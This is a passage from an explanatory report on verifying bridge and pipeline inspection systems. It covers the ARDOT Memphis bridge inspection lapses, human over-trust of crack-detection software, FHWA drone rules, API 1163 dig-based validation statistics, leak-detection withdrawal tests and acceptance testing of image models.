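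ARDOT had a procedure for rotating inspectors, but its internal review, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, found that the department rotated the "lead" inspector in its records while the same person kept inspecting the same arch spans. The inspection reports did not show who had examined which part, so a manager could not have spotted this from the paperwork. Colleagues had raised concerns about the inspector's work, but managers did not act adequately on them. Until 2017, ARDOT also had only one team of two to cover major bridges across the whole state.

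The Federal Highway Administration reviewed the program at ARDOT's request and found no compliance issues, although the program had missed a 65 cm crack for years. It made 18 recommendations, several on quality control. *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge* (Tudor, 2022) also lists 18 commendations. According to WREG, the review also found that ARDOT's manual required no special qualifications to inspect complex bridges and that staff struggled to keep track of policy changes sent by email.

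ARDOT has since replaced the managers of its heavy-bridge section. It said that the same inspector would no longer examine a heavy bridge twice in a row and that a licensed engineer would be on site. Its inspection guidelines (ARDOT, 2026) have separate sections on quality assurance by the districts and by the bridge inspection program.

Quality control based on the written report misses defects that appear in photographs but were never reported. Arizona Department of Transportation (2025), for example, tells its reviewers to check that every notable deficiency has supporting photographs. This check finds reported defects that lack photographs, but reviewers have to go through the photographs themselves to find unreported ones.

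### How much there is to review

After the closure, ARDOT planned to put drones in all ten of its districts, which will produce much more footage. Software can search all of it, including the parts no one was assigned to review, but a person still has to check what it finds.

Suppose a survey produces 10,000 images and the software makes false calls in 20 percent of them, the rate that Kompanets and colleagues measured on pictures of cracked steel. A person then has about 2,000 images to clear. At 30 seconds each, that takes nearly 17 hours.

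Plotting the marks on a three-dimensional model of the bridge is a safer way to save time than raising the confidence threshold. Because the pictures overlap, the same stain may appear in several of them, and a reviewer who sees all its marks in one place can dismiss them together. This works only if the marks are positioned accurately on the model.

### Kim and colleagues' experiment

The best evidence here on people working with crack-detection software is a small experiment, *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). Kompanets and colleagues cite it in support of using their network alongside an inspector. After training on sample pictures, six people drove a small wheeled robot around an enclosure where the researchers had pinned up printed pictures of cracked and sound concrete, and counted cracks on its video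 feed.

Each person did one three-minute run with plain video and one in which a neural network drew boxes around cracks. Half did the assisted run first, and the researchers rearranged the pictures between runs. With the boxes, participants found an average of 90 percent of the cracks, compared with 60 percent on plain video. They also rated the assisted task as less mentally demanding, at 3.2 out of 10 compared with 7.8.

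All six people improved. If the boxes made no difference and each person were equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the boxes helped in this setting. It gives only a rough idea of how much, and Kim and colleagues say it is too small to support conclusions about safety in operation.

The setting also favoured the software. The participants had little time and were searching while driving, so an aid that took over part of the search could help them more than it could help someone at a desk with a zoom button. The pictures were flat prints on a wall, without the rust, shadows and awkward angles of a real structure.

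Another weakness is that the researchers recorded only the total number of cracks each participant reported at the end of a run. A person who missed one crack and counted a stain as another would still give the right total. The experiment therefore cannot show how often people accepted a wrong box or found a crack that the network had missed, which an owner would need to know before relying on the combination of person and network. Participants said that false boxes distracted them from driving, and their frustration barely fell, from 5.0 to 4.8.

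### Over-trust and ignored findings

A reviewer can go wrong with software in two ways. *Automation bias*, or over-trust, means relying on the software so heavily that one stops checking independently. The reviewer can also dismiss correct findings out of habit after too many false ones, as controllers do with leak alarms. Let *m* be the share of cracks that the software marks, *r* the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct mark, and *s* the chance that the reviewer finds a crack the software has not marked. The share of cracks that the two find together is

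*P* = *mr* + (1 − *m*)*s*

The table's values for the reviewer's behaviour are invented, except the 60 percent found by a person working alone, which comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment. The last column represents software used on a kind of bridge its training did not cover.

| Reviewer's behaviour | *r* | *s* | Cracks found if software marks 90% | Cracks found if software marks 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
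| Works without software | | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| Checks the marks and still searches every picture | 0.95 | 0.60 | 92% | 74% |
| Looks only at marked pictures | 0.95 | 0 | 86% | 38% |
| Searches, but dismisses half the correct marks | 0.50 | 0.60 | 51% | 56% |

Over-trust is easy to fall into because it does little harm while the software works well. A reviewer who looks only at marked pictures then finds 86 percent of the cracks instead of 92, and has little reason to change. When the software is used on an unfamiliar bridge, a reviewer with the same habit misses 62 percent of the cracks, more than without the software. The reviewer's routine feels no different, because nothing shows that marks are missing.

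Owners usually buy such software to save reviewing time, and most of the saving comes from skipping unmarked images. Looking at all 10,000 images for 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, compared with 17 for the marked ones. An owner should choose the third row of the table, which gives the full saving, only after testing the software on similar bridges.

The Memphis bridge is a real example of over-trust, although in an instrument test rather than in software. The 1982 ultrasonic test of the weld that later broke recorded a one-inch flaw as slag, a harmless residue of welding, and missed two cracks several times longer. A Tennessee official told UALR Public Radio that repairs had made the weld unusually wide and that the testers probably did not scan far enough to the side, though he could not be certain.

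In 2011 the federal government warned states about hydrogen cracks in the type of steel used on the bridge and recommended ultrasonic testing of tie-girder welds "unless this verification has been previously conducted". The 1982 test met this exception, so nobody repeated it, even though the record did not establish that the test had covered the whole weld.

The opposite failure, ignoring a correct finding, happened at Marshall, where Enbridge's staff dismissed a real leak alarm as false.

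### What US rules let drones replace

The Federal Highway Administration's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022) govern highway bridge inspections. In explaining the rule, the agency wrote that proven advanced technologies may be used "to supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. A drone can therefore take some of the photographs for an inspection, but its flight does not count as the inspection. The wording is broad enough to cover software that finds damage in images, so a report of no damage from the software would not replace an inspector's examination either.

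The agency's main reason is that inspectors use more than their eyes. They tap concrete with a hammer to hear whether it has come loose inside, and they watch and listen as traffic crosses, which a drone cannot do. The agency's example of a good use for drones is taking aerial pictures of a river channel, because an inspector can compare them with pictures from the last visit. If the pictures show a worrying change, the inspector must follow up with physical methods. An owner who wants to try an unproven technology should still inspect by established methods and use the new one alongside them for comparison.

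The standards allow more choice of method for underwater inspections. They permit diving or "other appropriate techniques", and the agency accepts that imaging such as sonar may be needed where divers cannot work safely.

Steel members whose failure could bring down a span, such as the Memphis tie girders, need a hands-on inspection. An owner can avoid that requirement only by showing, with a nationally recognised method, that the bridge or the member itself has another way to carry the load. Photographs of the member in good condition do not remove the requirement.

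These limits guard against an owner replacing a careful inspector with a drone. They would not have helped at Memphis, where ARDOT kept the hands-on inspections and the drone recorded what the inspectors missed. The rule requires whoever sees a worrying change in a photograph to follow up, but it works only if someone reviews the photographs.

A *critical finding* is a structural or safety problem that needs immediate follow-up inspection or action. The 2022 rule sets minimum criteria for these findings, so states no longer define the term entirely for themselves, and it requires states to report them to the Federal Highway Administration in writing. Federal law also calls for reports on what the owner then did about them.

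One criterion is a rating of 2 ("critical") or worse, on a scale from 0 to 9, for the deck, the superstructure, the substructure or a culvert. The agency had proposed a threshold of 3 ("serious") but lowered it after states and others commented. A component rated 3 may still qualify on other grounds.

A contract for drone work or image-reading software can extend this duty to the people who handle the footage. It can require anyone who sees a possible critical finding to report it at once, even if that part of the bridge is outside their scope, as Michael Baker's team did on its own initiative in 2021. It can also name the engineer who takes the call, specify who examines footage of areas the survey was not meant to cover, and pay for that time.

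## Checking a system against independent measurements

To check whether a system's readings are right, an owner needs some ground truth that does not come from the same sensor, software or analyst. Pipeline operators have a detailed procedure for this in API 1163, the American Petroleum Institute's standard *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification*. The current, third edition dates from 2021, but at the end of 2022 US federal rules still referred to the second edition, from 2013 (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022, *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification*).

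### Before the first dig

According to *API 1163 3rd Edition* by Irth, a company that sells software for these checks, the third edition separates verification from validation. *Verification* confirms that the inspection run went to plan, and *validation* checks that its results are accurate. An operator should verify a run as soon as the vendor delivers its data quality report, because it is often too late to fix a problem with the run by the time the final list of defects arrives. Under these definitions, a verification dig is part of validation, despite its name.

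The operator also compares the tool's report with the pipeline's records to check that known valves, bends and changes in wall thickness appear in the right places. This takes little effort and catches large errors. On Line 6B, it would have shown that the crack tool's report overstated the wall thickness. It cannot be used to check the depth of corrosion, because the records do not contain it.

API 1163 has three levels of validation. Level 1 needs no new digs. An operator may stop there if the defects pose little risk or are too few for statistics, or if it has long experience with the tool on similar lines. At this level, the operator can compare the new readings with those from an earlier run. That would have been falsely reassuring at the Line 901 rupture site, where the readings from two runs agreed closely but were both far too shallow. Industry guidance that Irth cites sets a minimum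 of six data points for Level 2 and ten for Level 3, which also estimates the tool's bias and actual tolerance.

### Verification digs and the unity plot

In a verification dig, a crew excavates the pipe at a reported defect and measures the defect directly. Each site can cost $20,000 or more, according to *Bayesian Calibration of In-line Inspection Tool Tolerance* (Lee, 2020), and the crew works beside a live pipeline. An engineer then draws a *unity plot*, with each defect's reported depth along the bottom and its measured depth up the side. *Engineering Statistical Analysis and Visualization of Excavated Oil and Gas Pipeline Anomaly*, by Harper, McMahan and colleagues, explains how to read it. If the tool were perfect, every point would lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are defects deeper than reported, which are the dangerous ones. Points below it are defects whose depth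 the tool overstated, which lead to needless digs.

Two lines parallel to the diagonal mark the tool's tolerance, usually plus or minus 10 percent of the wall thickness for 80 percent of readings. The engineer counts how many points lie between them. If the tool meets that specification, the chance that exactly *x* of *n* independent readings fall within tolerance is

C(*n*, *x*) × 0.8ˣ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ˣ

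where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* readings from *n*. With ten digs, the chances for 0 to 5 readings add up to 3.3 percent. An operator who finds only five of ten within tolerance therefore has good reason to doubt the tool.

The second edition of API 1163 turns this reasoning into a pass mark. From the count, the engineer calculates the highest success rate that the data plausibly allow:

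*p*ᵤₚₚₑᵣ = *p̃* + *z*√(*p̃*(1 − *p̃*)/*ñ*), where *ñ* = *n* + *z*² and *p̃* = (*x* + *z*²/2)/*ñ*

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.645. The tool fails if *p*ᵤₚₚₑᵣ is below 80 percent. If five of ten readings are within tolerance, *p*ᵤₚₚₑᵣ is 73 percent and the tool fails, while with six it is 81 percent and the tool passes. The table applies the formula to larger numbers of digs. Its last column uses the tool from Line 901, which had 57 percent of its readings within tolerance.

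| Digs | Readings within tolerance needed to pass | Chance that a tool meeting its specification fails | Chance that the Line 901 tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3% | 56% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 17% |
| 30 | 21 | 6% | 10% |

With ten digs, the Line 901 tool would pass the test more often than not. A pass means only that the digs did not prove that the tool was inaccurate. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 80 percent of readings are within tolerance, an operator would need 14 digs with every reading within tolerance, since 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4 percent. The third edition calculates both ends of the confidence interval, so an operator can see how low and how high the success rate might be.

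Tools often fail this kind of check. In Harper and colleagues' example data, all three groups of tools failed. Irth compared 21 inspection providers with the usual specification for corrosion depth, and only one met it. Irth has a commercial interest in showing that tools need checking, and its customers probably did not choose their digs at random, so the figure may understate how many providers meet the specification. It is still good evidence that an operator should not rely on the stated tolerance without checking it.

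### What the count leaves out

Counting readings only as inside or outside the tolerance discards the size and direction of their errors. A reading 11 points too shallow and one 42 points too shallow each count as one failure. So does a reading 12 points too deep, which is an error on the safe side.

Counting the readings within tolerance can also miss a bias. Suppose the excavated defects are on average 6 points deeper than the tool reported, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. About 74 percent of readings would be within tolerance, so the tool would usually pass with ten digs. A *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error, which here gives 6/(6/√10), or 3.2. With ten digs, a value above 2.26 is significant at the 95 percent level, so the test would detect the bias.

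The operator can then correct the thousands of readings it will never check. Harper and colleagues do this by adding a fixed number of points to every depth or multiplying it by a ratio. They report that engineers generally prefer the ratio because it changes deep readings more than shallow ones. As a precaution, their program suggests only corrections that increase the measured depth.

An average over all defects can be misleading if the tool handles some types badly. Vendors often quote a tolerance of 15 points instead of 10 for long, narrow grooves along the pipe. A unity plot made from ordinary pits is weak evidence of how well the tool measures such grooves or corrosion under magnetic rust. Lee proposed separate tolerances for easy and difficult defects, but tested the idea only on simulated data.

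Field measurements also have errors. Suppose the tool meets its specification, so its errors have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and the field measurements' errors have the same standard deviation. The differences between the two then have a standard deviation of 11 points, and only 64 percent of them would be within 10 points. With 30 digs, the tool would probably fail the check because of the field crew's errors.

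API 1163 therefore allows a combined tolerance. If the tool and field tolerances are both 10 points and the errors are independent, the combined tolerance is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. But this makes it easier for a poor tool to pass. If the field measurements were exact, 73 percent of the Line 901 tool's readings would be within 14 points, compared with 57 percent within 10. ROSEN's *Improving Confidence In ILI Data Through In-Field Verification* argues for more accurate field measurements instead, since a few digs may decide whether an operator accepts thousands of readings. The problem is worse for cracks, where the field tolerance sometimes exceeds the tool's, according to World Pipelines (2023).

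### Why digs at reported defects say little about misses

Operators usually dig where the tool reported the worst damage, because those places may need repair anyway. Defects the tool missed are not in its report, so nobody digs for them. Irth notes that operators tend to focus on sizing accuracy when they validate a tool.

Choosing the worst readings also distorts the check on sizing. The deepest readings include a large share that are deep partly because of random error. Suppose true depths are normally distributed, with an average of 25 percent of the wall and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tool meets its specification and has no bias. The average true depth of defects that it reports as 60 percent deep would be

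25 + (60 − 25) × 10²/(10² + 7.8²) = 47 percent

Digs at those defects would make a sound tool seem to overestimate depth by 13 points. The same effect could hide a real tendency to underestimate it. An operator can avoid this by digging up defects with a range of reported depths and choosing some of the sites at random.

Kiefner and colleagues describe a case that shows how much digs can miss. In 1999 an operator ran a magnetic tool through a 23-mile gas pipeline to look for defects in its welded seam. The tool reported 190, and the operator examined the 15 that looked most like cracks. When the operator then filled the line with water and raised the pressure to 1.5 times the planned operating stress, the pipe failed in nine places.

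The tool had not reported seven of the nine defects, five of which were larger than its stated detection limits. It had reported the other two as ordinary seam irregularities, which the operator did not dig up. One of these two was reported as 30 percent of the wall deep but was actually 89 percent deep. Examining the 15 suspicious defects could not have revealed any of the nine.

Digging at random places on the pipe would rarely expose a missed defect. If a line has one missed defect every 16 km, a 10 m excavation has a 1 in 1,600 chance of exposing one. A crew can instead test all the pipe it exposes at each dig. In another of Kiefner and colleagues' cases, field measurements revealed a defect above the detection limits that the tool had missed.

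A water pressure test covers the whole line, but it finds only defects that fail at the test pressure and does not measure those that survive. A second tool that uses a different physical principle can find defects the first tool missed, unless both tools miss the same kind of defect.

NTSB reports that in-line inspection led to 663 repairs per 1,000 miles of gas pipeline assessed from 2010 to 2013, compared with 35 for pressure tests, and treats this as an argument for in-line inspection. The figure shows that in-line tools find a lot of damage, but it does not include the defects they missed. A pressure test also leads to a repair only where the pipe fails, and many of the defects repaired after in-line inspection might have survived such a test.

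Kiefner and colleagues recommend pressure tests, cutting out samples to break open in a laboratory, and testing the field crews. In the crew tests, technicians measure seam defects in sample pipe without knowing their sizes, and a laboratory then measures the same defects. The benefit of testing crews this way has not been measured, but the need for it is well supported. On one of the pipelines, the field measurements of both depth and length correlated poorly with the laboratory's.

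### Withdrawing oil to test leak detection

An operator can test leak detection directly by taking oil out of a working pipeline. Enbridge's *A ‘hands-on’ leak detection method* describes how staff connect a metering unit and storage tanks to the line, withdraw oil at a controlled rate, watch how the software responds, and pump the oil back. They repeat the test while the line is starting, stopping, shut in and running at various rates. Enbridge carried out 75 withdrawal tests at 21 locations in the five years to 2017.

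That is fewer than four tests per location, and each pipeline has its own meters and flow conditions. If the software detected four out of four withdrawals of the same size, an owner could be 95 percent confident only that it detects more than 47 percent of such leaks (0.47⁴ is about 5 percent). To judge performance, the owner also needs to know the size of each withdrawal, the time to the alarm, and which withdrawals caused no alarm.

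The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Pipeline Leak Detection Technology* (2012) reports a withdrawal test in which a newer tool cut detection time to under one hour, from fourteen hours with the system already on the pipeline. For a leak of 1,000 barrels a day, that would reduce the loss before the alarm from about 580 barrels to about 40. This benefit was measured, but for only one tool on one pipeline. Lowering the alarm threshold can also make software detect leaks faster, so a fair comparison also counts false alarms over several weeks of normal operation.

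US rules for underground fuel tanks require a tightness test on a tank or its piping to detect a leak of 0.10 gallons an hour at least 95 percent of the time, with false alarms no more than 5 percent of the time (EPA 2014). The agency explains that manufacturers had tested their equipment in many different ways and that owners could not sort through the conflicting sales claims. A tester who allows no misses needs 59 simulated leaks to show a 95 percent detection rate with 95 percent confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8 percent). Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent takes another 59 tests with no leak and no false alarms.

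A standard as sensitive as the one for tanks would not work for the software on a long pipeline in operation. The tank standard is 2.4 gallons a day, whereas a volume balance on a large line can miss thousands of gallons a day. A pipeline owner could still specify a leak size, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate together. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, a federal rule, requires operators of hazardous liquid pipelines to use an industry document, API 1130, when they design, operate and test leak detection software. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation warns that detecting leaks of 1 percent of daily flow is not always good enough.

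A withdrawal test shows that the software can detect a slow seep like the one at Twin Oaks only if someone withdraws oil that slowly. It also may not test the people who answer the alarm. At Marshall the software raised its alarm within about five minutes, so it might well have passed a withdrawal test, but the spill grew because staff explained the alarm away. An unannounced withdrawal, with a supervisor ready to intervene, would test the controllers too.

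### Sensors that do not share a fault

Adding sensors protects an owner only if one event is unlikely to disable all of them. If a level sensor has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at any moment and faults are independent, two sensors would both be wrong 0.01 percent of the time. If one fault in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a shared mounting or calibration, both would be wrong about 0.11 percent of the time. Adding a third identical sensor lowers this only to 0.10 percent. A sensor of a different kind on a separate mounting would help more. The failure at Taum Sauk illustrates this, since all the pressure sensors there were in one loose pipe.

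In a known-input test, an engineer exposes the sensor to a quantity that has been measured another way. The engineer can lower a pressure sensor to a measured depth, or park a weighed truck on a bridge and compare the strain reading with the calculated one. The test should include the alarm or automatic stop, since a correct reading doesn't help if the program doesn't act on it. The test reveals only the faults present that day, so the owner has to repeat it.

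Plausibility checks run continuously. If pumps add *Q* cubic metres of water a minute to a reservoir with a surface area of *A* square metres, the level should rise by *Q*/*A* metres a minute. Software can raise an alarm when the reported rise is very different from this. The check catches sudden errors and frozen readings. But a sensor that drifts by a centimetre a day would pass it every minute, and only a comparison with an independent reading would reveal the drift.

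Most evidence for plausibility checks is retrospective. Such a check would have raised an alarm at Taum Sauk, but accident records do not show how many false alarms it would cause in ordinary use.

### Accepting an image model

Before relying on software that finds damage in photographs, owners should test it on photographs of their own structures. Published scores are a poor substitute because results can vary greatly from one set of photographs to another, as RUC-Net's did.

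A sound test uses pictures drawn at random from complete surveys of several structures that the supplier has never used for training, so that most show undamaged surfaces with the usual stains, joints and shadows. The supplier should not see these pictures, or it could adjust the software to suit them. Inspectors examine the same surfaces at arm's length, without seeing the software's output, and record the size of each defect. The owner fixes the confidence threshold before running the software, then counts misses by defect size, as in a probability of detection trial, and separately counts false calls on pictures of undamaged surfaces.

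The benchmark by Farronato and colleagues has a useful procedure for checking the labels in such a test set. The team wrote separate instructions for each type of camera and structure, and added difficult examples as they came up. For each new combination, annotators first labelled a pilot of 10 to 50 pictures. The team then checked a tenth of each full batch and sent the batch back if more than 10 percent of the labels were false calls or more than 10 percent of the defects were missing. They checked all of the first five batches to confirm that a one-tenth sample was enough.

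An owner checking a system should include pictures without defects, which the benchmark lacked. The owner's inspectors should also look for defects on the structure itself, because even careful labelling of photographs will miss a crack that the camera did not record.

The owner has to repeat the test after any change of camera, software version or type of structure. For a software update, the owner can run both versions on the same pictures and look at the defects that only one version finds. Suppose the old version finds nine defects that the new one misses, and the new one finds two that the old one misses. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 3 percent of the time, so the update has probably made detection worse. For a new camera, the drone has to photograph the same structure with both cameras on the same day.

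### Re-inspecting areas reported clear

Once the software is in use, the owner sees its false calls because someone has to dismiss them, but its misses go unnoticed. The owner can check for misses by sending inspectors to examine, hands-on, a random sample of the areas that the software reported clear.

This takes more inspections than an owner might expect. Suppose a bridge has 5,000 patches of surface, of which 250 are damaged, and the software finds 200 of those. If it makes no false calls, it reports 4,800 patches clear, of which 50, about 1 percent, are damaged. If inspectors examined 100 of the clear patches, they would have a 35 percent chance of finding no damage, although the software had missed a fifth of the damaged patches. They would need to examine about 290 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss. If the inspectors find only 65 percent of defects, as in the Purdue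 trial, they would need to examine about 440.

Owners can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where damage is likely or would be most dangerous, such as the welds of members that have no backup. They can also combine results from many bridges, as long as the camera, software and type of structure are the same.

Most recent guidance on AI for inspection, including that from Kompanets and colleagues and from the Michigan team, consists of recommendations whose effects have not been measured. The Missouri and Michigan trials do not count as acceptance results because neither reports misses and false calls against known damage. The weld trial at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is a better model for owners because it checked a vendor's software against known flaws.

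### Limits of these checks

Cost keeps the samples small. In the cases where Kiefner and colleagues could count both reported defects and field examinations, operators had examined between 1.5 and 38 percent of the defects. One pipeline had 1,668 reported defects and 29 field examinations. At $20,000 each, another 30 examinations would cost $600,000, which could pay for repairs elsewhere.

Owners cannot use the absence of accidents as a check either, because failures are rare. If a pipeline has run for ten years without a rupture, its owner can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that ruptures happen less than about 0.3 times a year, or roughly once in three years, and few owners would accept a risk close to that limit.

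Vendors also hold much of the evidence. Irth, for example, has the data behind its comparison of 21 providers, and the inspection companies hold their own calibration tests. To avoid gaps like those in the Danville inspection report, an owner can write a contract that requires the vendor to supply the raw recordings, settings and reporting criteria, so that another analyst can examine the same data.

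Even the independent measurement often depends on someone's judgement. A technician with a pit gauge has to pick the deepest point by eye, as Lee points out, and will understate the depth if the choice is wrong. People in the industry believe that better-trained technicians measure more accurately, so Harper and colleagues let users sort the results by the technician's level of training, though they describe the evidence for this belief as anecdotal. An owner can measure how much results vary between technicians by having two of them size the same defects without seeing each other's results. Close agreement would not rule out an error that both make, so some defects still have to go to a laboratory.
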